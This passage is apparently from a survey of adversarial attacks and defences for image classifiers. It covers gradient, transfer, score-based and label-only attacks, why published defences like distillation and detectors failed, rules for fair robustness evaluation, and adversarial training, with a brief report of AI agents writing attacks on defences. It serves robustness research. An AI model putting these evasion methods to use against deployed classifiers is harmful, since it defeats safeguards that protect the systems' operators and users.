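Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, and the best and worst differed by a factor of three in the quality of their results. Some candidates are nearly flat around the original image and steep near the decision boundary, so no single value of c suits the whole search. If c is too small, the attack never moves away from the original image. If c is too large, the attack settles on the first misclassified image it reaches, regardless of its distance from the original. The attacker finds a good value by binary search, trying 20 values of c with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each.

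The attacker also takes two steps to keep the result a valid image. The first is to adjust a variable w instead of the pixels themselves, and set each pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. The second is to round each pixel at the end to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Sometimes the changes are so small that rounding undoes the attack, and the attacker has to restore it with a further search over single pixels. In one extreme case on ImageNet, the attack needed to alter only the last bit of each pixel.

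The attack succeeded on every image tested against networks protected by defensive distillation, a defence that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. However, the distance it finds is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work, because gradient searches can get stuck and may miss a smaller one.

### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who can't see the target's parameters can run any of these attacks on a surrogate model and send the results to the target. Their success depends on how similar the two models' errors are. Carlini and Wagner proposed raising κ so that the surrogate misclassifies the examples by a wider margin, which makes them more likely to fool the target too.

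Mądry and colleagues measured how much the choice of surrogate matters. Their target, a network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. They ran seven steps of projected gradient descent on each of three models, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, and gave the altered images to the target.

| Model the attack was run on | Target's accuracy | Share of its correct answers lost |
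|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 50.0% | about 43% |
| A copy trained separately in the same way | 64.2% | about 26% |
| A copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% | about 1.5% |

The attacker who knew how the target had been trained kept more than half of the white-box attack's effect, while the one who copied only the architecture kept almost none. This supports Fenaux and Kerschbaum's complaint that "black-box" is too imprecise a description of what an attacker knows. The best attack on a surrogate also may not transfer best. A 30-step attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss was about as strong as projected gradient descent when run directly on the target, but when transferred from the separately trained copy, it left the target's accuracy at 78.7%.

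Success rates against undefended targets can be far higher. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reports rates of up to 100% in certain settings for attackers who fooled several surrogates at once. An attacker without training data can also invent inputs and have the target label them. Brendel and colleagues noted that this had worked on simple data such as digits, but that nobody had yet shown it to work on varied photographs.

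Transfer can also show that a white-box test is weak. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a network trained to resist the fast gradient sign method misclassified 17.9% of the examples made for it directly, but 19.6% of those made for an ordinary network. Attacking the first network directly had therefore missed some of its errors.

### Estimating gradients from scores

Some systems return a score for each label with every answer. An attacker could raise one pixel slightly, see how the scores change, and build up the gradient pixel by pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, however, so a single gradient would take about that many queries. Most score-based attacks instead nudge all the pixels at once in a random direction u and record how much the loss changes. The average of

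u · [L(x + hu) − L(x)] / h

over many random directions, with h a small step, points roughly along the gradient.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) showed in *Square Attack* that an attacker can do better without estimating gradients. Their attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by the full ε at random in each colour channel. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each channel within it to +ε or −ε from the original, and sends the result to the model. If this reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label, the attack keeps the square. Otherwise it discards it. The squares cover 5% of the image at first and shrink as the search continues.

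Squares work well because image networks apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, and a solid block fills more of these patches than scattered pixels do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at random places with random signs, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 401.

Successful Square Attacks took an average of 31, 73 and 197 queries on three ImageNet networks, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps) and a limit of 10,000 queries. Bandits, which estimates gradients, took an average of 394, 727 and 957 on the same networks and failed more often. For both attacks, any wrong label counted as a success.

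They then used an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 to attack digit classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. Projected gradient descent left 69.2% accuracy after one run and 36.0% after 100 restarts, while one run of Square Attack left 2.4%. The gradients pointed the white-box attack in the wrong direction, a problem called gradient masking. Square Attack uses no gradients, so the result doesn't contradict the conjecture about gradient attacks, but it shows that a model can withstand projected gradient descent and still have adversarial examples for almost every input. Square Attack later became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test suite.

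### Attacks that use only the label

Many systems return only a label. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who also saw only labels, worked from a legitimate email towards the intended spam. Brendel and colleagues applied the same idea to deep networks in the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original photograph, such as random noise, and moves towards the photograph. At each step, the attack makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the photograph the same, then a small move towards it. It keeps the result only if the label still differs from the photograph's. It adjusts the length of the sideways moves so that the label still differs after about half of them.

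An attacker who wants a particular wrong label starts from a real picture of that class. In one run, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a dalmatian and altered it to bring it closer to a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the image looked plainly like a cat to a human, but the network still classified it as a dalmatian.

On ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it used about 1.2 million predictions per image, compared with 16,000 predictions and the same number of gradient computations for Carlini-Wagner. Much of the difference comes from refining changes that are already imperceptible, so an attacker who only wants an imperceptible change can stop far earlier.

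The Boundary Attack also throws away what it could learn from a rejected step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer. Their attack finds a point x on the decision boundary and sends B copies of it, each nudged by a small amount h in a random direction u. Let φ be +1 if the model returns a wrong label and −1 if it returns the correct one. Then

(1/B) Σ φ(x + h·u_b) u_b

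points approximately in the direction in which the model becomes more wrong. The attack takes a step that way, shortening it if necessary until the label is wrong, and then returns to the boundary by binary search between the new point and the original image. The first round uses 100 nudged copies, and later rounds use more.

With 1,000 queries per image on an ImageNet network, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 change was 9.75, compared with 36.86 for the Boundary Attack. With 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.84 and 2.71. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.84 is about half a brightness step per value. Getting a particular wrong label required a much larger change, with a median of 10.95 even after 20,000 queries.

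Query counts matter because providers can limit them. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, 20,000 queries take about 11 minutes and 1.2 million take about 11 hours, during which the provider might well notice a stream of nearly identical images. Later work has further reduced the number of queries needed. *ADBA* (2024) observes that an attacker can compare two directions by trying both at the same distance, without finding exactly where the boundary lies in each. If only one produces an error, that direction is better, and the attacker saves the queries that a binary search would have used.

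### Universal perturbations

All of these attacks compute a new change for each input. A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on many inputs. The attacker collects N sample images and looks for one δ within the budget that maximises

(1/N) Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

Projected gradient descent can solve this if it averages the gradient over the images before each step. The attacker then has to test δ on images outside the sample, because a change that works only on the sample isn't universal.

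The linear model shows why such changes can exist. Its worst change, −ε sign(w), doesn't depend on the input. In the example with 1,000 weights, this change lowers every score by 1.0, which changes the predicted class of every input whose score lies between 0 and 1. In a network, the gradient varies from image to image, so the best δ for each image is partly different. A universal change therefore usually needs a larger budget than one made for a single image.

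The Square Attack results are some indirect evidence that this isn't always a serious obstacle. On VGG-16, one of the three ImageNet networks, the median number of queries was 1, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. The attack draws those stripes at random, independently of the image. If random stripes fool the network on half of the images on average, some fixed pattern of stripes must do at least as well.

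A universal perturbation suits an attacker who can't see the input in advance, such as someone who sticks a transparent film on a camera lens. The attacker does all the computation before the first use, so repeating the attack requires no more.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker doesn't always control exactly what reaches the model. A camera may see a printed sign from any angle, and some defences crop or resize each image at random before classifying it. A change tuned to one exact arrangement of pixels can stop working after a slight rotation. Expectation over transformation is a method for finding changes that survive. The attacker lists the transformations t that may occur and how likely each one is, and maximises the average loss over them:

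maximise E[L(θ, t(x + δ), y)] over all δ within the budget.

In practice, the attacker draws a few dozen random transformations at each step, computes the gradient through each one, and moves along the average gradient.

A two-pixel model is enough to show the effect. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for the left pixel and −0.1 for the right, the attacker wants to lower the score, and the image is mirrored half of the time before it reaches the model. An attacker who ignores the mirroring lowers the left pixel by ε and raises the right one by ε. The score falls by 0.4ε in the ordinary view, but in the mirrored view the pixels swap places and it rises by 0.4ε. Each pixel's average weight over the two views is 0.1, so it is better to lower both by ε. The score then falls by 0.2ε in either view, which is half the largest drop possible in a single view.

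A high average loss can hide views in which the attack fails, because a very high loss in a few views can make up for a low loss in the rest. A tester should therefore also report the share of views in which the model makes a mistake. The method is also limited by its list of transformations, and nobody can list every change in light, distance and camera for a physical object.

### The attacks compared

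Universal perturbations and expectation over transformation change the objective, so a tester can combine them with most of the other attacks.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | What the attacker optimises | Use in evaluation now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Full model | Loss within a budget, in one step | Quick check; too weak to support a claim of robustness |
| Projected gradient descent | Full model | Loss within a budget, over many steps and restarts | Usual first test of a defence with a stated budget |
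| Carlini-Wagner | Full model, including logits | Size of the change plus a penalty on the logits | Measuring the distance to the nearest known error; its loss also serves in other attacks |
| Transfer | Surrogate model; similar data or training helps | Loss of the surrogate | Simulating an attacker without the model; exposing weak white-box tests |
| Square Attack | Scores for each label | The correct label's lead, by random search | Detecting gradient masking; part of AutoAttack |
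| Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | Final label only | Distance to the original image | Testing systems that return only labels; second check for gradient masking |
| Universal perturbation | Usually the full model and sample inputs | Average loss over many inputs | Testing against attackers who cannot fit the change to each input |
| Expectation over transformation | Usually the full model and the likely transformations | Average loss over random views | Testing randomised defences and physical objects |

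## Why did so many defences fail, and what counts as a fair test?

Most early defences failed because they left a model's errors in place and only stopped familiar attacks from finding them. Developers tested their defences with attacks designed for ordinary models and, when those attacks failed, concluded that the defended models were robust. Other researchers then adapted the attacks to the defences and found the errors. The defences' four main mechanisms, sometimes combined, were hiding the gradients that attacks follow, altering each input before classifying it, adding randomness, and trying to detect and reject adversarial inputs.

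### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make a network's gradients too small to be useful. They adapted distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one by using the large network's output probabilities instead of plain labels. If the large network gives a digit a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 10% chance of being a 1, those probabilities contain information that the label "7" omits. In defensive distillation, both networks have the same design, and the aim is to make the second network's output change less when the input changes slightly.

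The flattening comes from a setting called the temperature, T, in the softmax function that turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, so a network has to learn logits that lie far apart to be confident. The developer trains both networks at a high temperature and then sets the temperature back to 1 for use, but the logits stay far apart.

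Suppose there are two labels and the temperature T is 20. To give the correct label a probability of 0.95, the network needs a gap of 20 × ln 19, or about 59, between the two logits. At T = 1, the same gap gives the wrong label a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. The probability p changes with the gap at a rate of p(1 − p), which is also about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, compared with about 0.05 for an ordinary network that is 95% confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, the distilled network's probability for the correct label rounds to exactly 1, so the computed gradient can be zero.

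Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation could reduce the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of their attack fell from 87.89% to 5.11%.

However, dividing every logit by 20 doesn't change which one is highest. Resetting the temperature therefore changes the network's confidence, but the network still misclassifies every input at T = 1 that it misclassified at T = 20. An attacker can recover usable gradients by dividing the logits by a large constant before the softmax. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead uses the difference between logits, which doesn't pass through the softmax and so keeps a usable gradient.

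Defensive distillation is therefore a case of gradient masking, as *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* also notes. It hides the gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples.

### Preprocessing and the smooth stand-in

Other developers tried to clean each image before passing it to the network. Guo and others cropped and rescaled images, reduced the number of brightness levels, applied JPEG compression, filled in randomly deleted pixels, or rebuilt the image from patches of clean images. In their ImageNet tests, the best method kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack they tried.

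Reducing the number of brightness levels erases many small changes and also removes the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Pixels of 0.30 and 0.31 both become 0.25, so the computed gradient is zero.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, solved this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessing step g to get the model's output. When working backwards to compute the gradient, the attacker replaces g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Because a cleaned image should look much like the original, the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing, which gives

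∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.25, learns that a brighter pixel would increase the loss, and raises the pixel in small steps. The output stays the same until the pixel passes 0.375 and the defence rounds it up to 0.5. The attacker has then changed the pixel by about 0.08, but the classifier's input has changed by 0.25, so here the defence has made the attack stronger. The approximate gradient is always slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. Against Guo and others' best defence, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget they had considered.

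Athalye and colleagues used a similar stand-in against thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The stand-in replaces each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The developers had combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network did not learn to resist a strong one.

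The original results already showed that the white-box test was weak. Examples made on a different model reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

### Randomisation

Xie and others rescaled each 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels per side, then padded it with zeros to 331 by 331, placing the image at a random position. A change tuned to one size and position may not work at another. The strongest attack they tried optimised over a small fixed set of sizes and positions. It left the network with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible".

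Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, drawing fresh random arrangements at each step and following the average gradient. They didn't need to try every arrangement because a sample can estimate the average, just as an opinion poll's precision depends mainly on how many people the pollster asks, not on how many live in the country. The attack reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted it as successful on an image only if the network got that image wrong in all ten runs.

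The number of possible random choices is therefore a poor measure of security. Another randomised defence switches off units inside the network at random, and ten draws per step gave the attacker a usable gradient.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

These defences were among nine that Athalye and colleagues took from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine included every accepted defence that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, including one that its developers had proposed only as a detection method. The researchers found that seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and they sorted the causes of the masking into three kinds.

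| Kind of masked gradient | Cause | Attacker's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step without a usable slope, or unstable arithmetic | Use a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic | Random choices at test time | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long loop of computation before classification | Search over a variable that makes the loop unnecessary, or use a stand-in |

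A loop in a defence can hinder gradient-based attacks because the gradient through it is a product with one factor per step. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. PixelDefend used a loop to move each image towards one that a generative model considered likely, and its developers thought that an attack through the whole loop would be impractical. An attack that computed gradients using a substitute for the loop reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9%.

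The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely. Against the seventh, Defense-GAN, they succeeded on 45% of the digits. The two defences without masked gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of either below what its developers had claimed. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues. The developers of the other had claimed much less, only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015.

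### Detecting adversarial inputs

A network that can't classify adversarial examples correctly might still recognise and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They first used attacks that ignored the detector, then attacks with full knowledge of it, and, where it made sense, attacks with knowledge of its type but not its parameters.

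Grosse and others retrained a classifier with an extra label for adversarial inputs. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks designed for the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The detector had learned to recognise the output of one attack, and a new attack could produce inputs that looked different.

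Gong and others used a separate network as the detector, which meant that an attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into one. Let Z_F(x) be the classifier's logits for its N labels and Z_D(x) the detector's score, which is positive for inputs it considers adversarial. They added one more label with the score

(Z_D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z_F(x)ⱼ.

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 10. A detector score of 0.2 gives the extra label a logit of 12, so it wins, while a score of −0.2 gives it a logit of 8, so it loses. Any attack that makes a chosen ordinary label win therefore fools both networks. This attack also succeeded every time, with changes of about the same size.

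Some detectors relied on a peculiarity of the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial digits differed from real ones in directions in which real digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the pictures, where real digits are almost always completely black and attacks leave slightly brighter pixels. An attacker could therefore evade detection by leaving the edges unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, the difference disappeared.

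Feinman and others built the hardest detector to beat. It ran the network repeatedly with different units switched off and rejected inputs whose predictions varied. It caught 95% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, and still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner tried their combined-network trick. They realised that the detector measured variation in the probabilities, not the logits, which gave the optimiser the same trouble as with distillation. They then averaged a logit loss over several fixed versions of the network, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. The changes on CIFAR-10 had to be five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the defence worked.

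Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their developers believed, even when the attacker ignored them. Against attackers who took them into account, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks that defeated several combinations of detectors with small changes to the input, and concludes that the combinations were not significantly more resilient than their individual parts.

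### Adaptive tests that were too weak

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence with knowledge of how that defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that developers tested almost no defences this way in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got around all of them using only known techniques.

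They had chosen defences that illustrated different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen isn't an estimate of the failure rate among all published defences. It does suggest that passing peer review and the developers' own adaptive test was weak evidence of robustness. Five of the results on CIFAR-10 show what went wrong:

| Defence | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy after the re-test | Weakness of the earlier test |
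|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest outputs in each layer, plus adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on transfer attacks and on gradients valid only over tiny distances |
| Training with a loss based on distances to fixed points | 24% | under 0.5% | Used a standard loss unsuited to the model's logits |
| Combining several networks through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% | Computed gradients through unstable arithmetic |
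| Training several networks to make different predictions | 48.4% | 0% | Stopped the attack after too few steps |
| Averaging predictions over mixtures with other images | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients |

The budget was about 0.031, or 0.01 for the networks trained to make different predictions. Mixing each image with others added almost nothing, since the same network had 42.5% accuracy without that step.

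In the first defence, a tiny change to the image could alter which outputs a layer kept, so the loss jumped. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed it by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near the image. The defence that used distances to fixed points had the same problem as distillation, with its highest logit near 0 and the rest near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy only to 18%, but an attack that worked directly with the distances broke the defence.

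Breaking the networks trained to make different predictions took no special insight. The original test had used ten steps of projected gradient descent. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and three repetitions reduced it to 7%. Adding a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary, reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to 0%.

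Tramèr and colleagues also re-tested a detector that added noise to an image and checked whether the logits changed much. It worked against standard attacks because the Carlini-Wagner attack produces images very close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label, while projected gradient descent produces images with abnormally high confidence. Its developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues' new attack took a real image of another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's, both with and without noise. The detection rate fell to zero, lower than the false-alarm rate on ordinary images.

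### Rules for a fair test

In their guide, Carlini and colleagues turned the lessons of the earlier failures into rules, and the thirteen re-tests provided more examples. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, so an evaluator must design the attack after the defence is complete, and design a new one if the developer then changes the defence.

The attack should cover the whole defence, including any preprocessing or detector, and its loss should rise only when the attack gets closer to success. If the loss can rise at other times, even a perfect optimiser can return an image that doesn't fool the model. Optimising the loss is a separate problem, and a search without gradients sometimes does it better.

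Several checks compare a stronger attacker with a weaker one:

- Many small steps should fool the model at least as often as a single large one.
- An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who can only query the model or transfer examples from another.
- A larger perturbation budget should never reduce the attack's success rate.
- Random sampling within the budget should not find errors that a gradient search misses.

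If the supposedly stronger attack does worse in any of these comparisons, the evaluator should suspect a problem with that attack rather than credit the defence. Thermometer encoding's developers could have noticed such a problem from the 67% and 80% figures.

Another check is to remove the budget. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so accuracy must fall to zero. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then get more than 10% right. The developers of the error-correcting code reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. They took the falling accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, although an attack that worked properly could not have left it that high.

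An evaluator should also double the number of attack steps and check that the result stays the same, which would have exposed the ten-step test. For a randomised defence, the evaluator can fix the random choices. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't what stopped it, and the attack is faulty. Anyone who proposes a detector should also report its false alarms. One version of the retrained classifiers could detect 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary images.

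When an evaluator runs several attacks, an image should count as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another succeeds on images 4 to 7. Each alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves only 30%.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically. A useless defence could pass every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known at the time, didn't pass them all. The checks can reveal a bad test, but they can't prove that nobody will find a better attack.

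### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard set of attacks at least prevents developers from choosing settings that are too weak. Croce and Hein introduced one called AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model and dataset:

| Part | Method | What it contributes |
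|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss | A stronger version of the standard test |
| APGD-DLR | The same search with a loss based on differences between logits | Works when softmax has flattened the gradients |
| FAB | A gradient search for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary | Finds errors that searches for the highest loss can miss |
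| Square Attack | A random search that uses scores but no gradients | Can succeed when the gradients are masked |

The DLR loss takes the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the logits are 60, 5 and 0 and the first label is correct, the ratio is 55/60, or about 0.92. Dividing all three logits by 20 leaves the ratio unchanged, so enlarging the logits, as distillation did, isn't enough to weaken this loss. The attack changes the image to make the ratio as small as possible, and the network misclassifies the image once the ratio falls below zero.

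AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks did very badly on certain models, but at least one always worked well. Even when two attacks reduced a model's accuracy to similar levels, they often succeeded on different images.

*RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. The leaderboard excludes ordinary models, so it is hard to see how much accuracy on unaltered images a robust model has lost.

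A fixed set of attacks can't test every kind of defence equally well. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need usable gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs scores it can compare between queries. A model that hides its gradients and randomises its outputs interferes with all four. AutoAttack also has no attack designed for an unfamiliar detector. Its results are therefore most comparable between deterministic models with usable gradients, and other defences need tests designed for them.

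The leaderboard can include results from such tests. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that it listed more than 120 models and gave each one's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best-known accuracy. A stronger attack designed for one model can lower the second figure without changing the first.

### How much depends on the evaluator's skill?

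One objection to adaptive testing is that its results depend as much on the evaluator as on the defence. A defence may survive because it works or because the evaluator didn't find the right attack, so two evaluators may reach different results for the same model. The failed first attack on Feinman and others' detector shows that even experts can miss an attack that works.

But the objection applies only to failed attacks. If an attack succeeds, anyone can check that the altered image is within the budget and that the model gets it wrong. If an attack fails, the result is only an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and how close that limit is to the truth depends on the attacker's skill. A defence therefore deserves more weight if independent teams have tried to break it. Such attempts were rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested old defences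 for every ten that proposed new ones. The work was also slow. In the study of the ICLR defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

AutoAttack, which combines four attacks chosen by hand, removes much of the evaluator's discretion. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* later automated the choice of attacks, using a program to assemble the combination from a set of components. The program is limited to those components, however, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

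The strength of a standard attack also depends on its implementation. *AttackBench* (2024) compares more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Developers of new attacks had often reported improvements over older ones based on unfair comparisons, with different settings and numbers of calls to the model. Under the same conditions, very few attacks beat all the others. Many implementations had faults that kept them from finding better solutions or from running at all. An evaluation is therefore incomplete if it names the attack but not the code and settings.

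In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models could do an expert's work by giving AI agents the code of published defences and having them write attacks without human help. The best agent they designed broke 75% of the defences that resembled homework exercises but only 13% of those from real research. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences.

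These figures date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do. But the agent that was better at the tidy exercises was worse at the real defences, so success on such exercises is a misleading measure of skill. Real defences are harder partly because an attacker has to understand the research code, and often repair it, before starting the attack. If agents become reliable at attacking real defences, every new defence could face many independent adaptive attacks before publication, for much less money than a team of specialists would cost. These attacks would still give only an upper limit on a defence's robust accuracy, but a more informative one than its developers' own attacks can provide.

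## How far does training on adversarial examples help?

When Athalye and colleagues attacked the ICLR defences, only the two that used adversarial training without masking gradients kept the accuracy their developers had claimed. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels of the altered images. On CIFAR-10, the best network trained this way now classifies about 75% of test images correctly under attack at the usual budget of 8/255, while an ordinary network gets almost none right. The method takes a lot of computation and somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it may not protect against changes that were absent from training.

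### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues state the aim as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the average runs over images x with labels y. The inner problem is the attacker's, who looks for the change δ that gives the highest loss. The outer problem is the developer's, who looks for parameters θ that keep even this worst loss low. If the worst loss for an image is close to zero, no change within the budget can fool the network on that image.

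Nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a large network, so they estimated it with projected gradient descent. For CIFAR-10, the loop ran as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image using the network's current parameters, with seven steps of 2 brightness levels and a budget of 8.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels of the originals.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.
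5. Discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst change to an image depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient computed at the worst-case image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because real networks aren't smooth everywhere and the attack finds only approximate maxima. In practice, the loss on altered images still fell steadily.

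Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Robust networks also need to be larger, because the decision boundary has to go around the whole box of allowed changes at each image instead of just separating the images. When Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained very small networks on handwritten digits, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

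### Weak attacks and false robustness

The attack used during training may miss the worst-case loss, but it can't exceed it. The training loss can therefore fall either because the network has become harder to fool or because the attack has become worse at fooling it. The developer wants a network that is harder to fool, but the optimiser lowers the loss in whichever way is easier.

The fast gradient sign method makes the second route easy because it tries only one point per image. The network can learn to classify that point correctly while making the loss curve between the image and that point, so the gradient no longer points towards errors elsewhere in the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against this attack at large budgets had no robustness to projected gradient descent and also did poorly on unaltered images. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough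 to linear that one step finds nearly the same examples as many steps.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows how abruptly one-step training can fail. On CIFAR-100, one-step training with added noise came within about one point of ten-step training at the three smaller perturbation budgets. At the smallest, accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.7% with one-step training and 23.8% with ten-step training. At the largest, one-step training fell to 0.00%, while ten-step training kept 4.13%. A developer who monitored training with the same one-step attack could have missed the collapse.

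Precomputed examples fail for a simpler reason. Suppose a developer attacks a finished network once, adds the altered images to the training set and trains a new network. The new network learns to classify the images that fooled the old one, but it has different parameters and so makes different errors. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter had the same problem, because it was designed to counter a spammer who was still targeting its predecessor. Training on examples generated using other networks can help against transfer attacks, but Mądry and colleagues point out that a white-box attacker can still reliably fool the resulting network.

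TRADES, a method that Zhang and others introduced in 2019, keeps the attack in the loop but changes the loss:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ),

where p is the network's list of label probabilities and KL measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards the correct label on the original image. The second penalises the network for changing its answer under attack, whether or not the answer was right. If a network calls a blurred cat a dog with the same probabilities before and after every allowed change, the second term is zero, whereas the loss of Mądry and colleagues would still penalise the error on the altered image. The developer can use β to choose how much accuracy on originals to give up for stability. Bartoldson and colleagues set it to 5. TRADES still needs a strong attack to estimate its second term, so it doesn't remove the problem of false robustness.

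### Robust accuracy from 2017 to now

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack. By 2023, the best published figure under AutoAttack, a harsher test, was about 71%. Much of the increase came from larger networks and training on up to 50 million AI-generated images.

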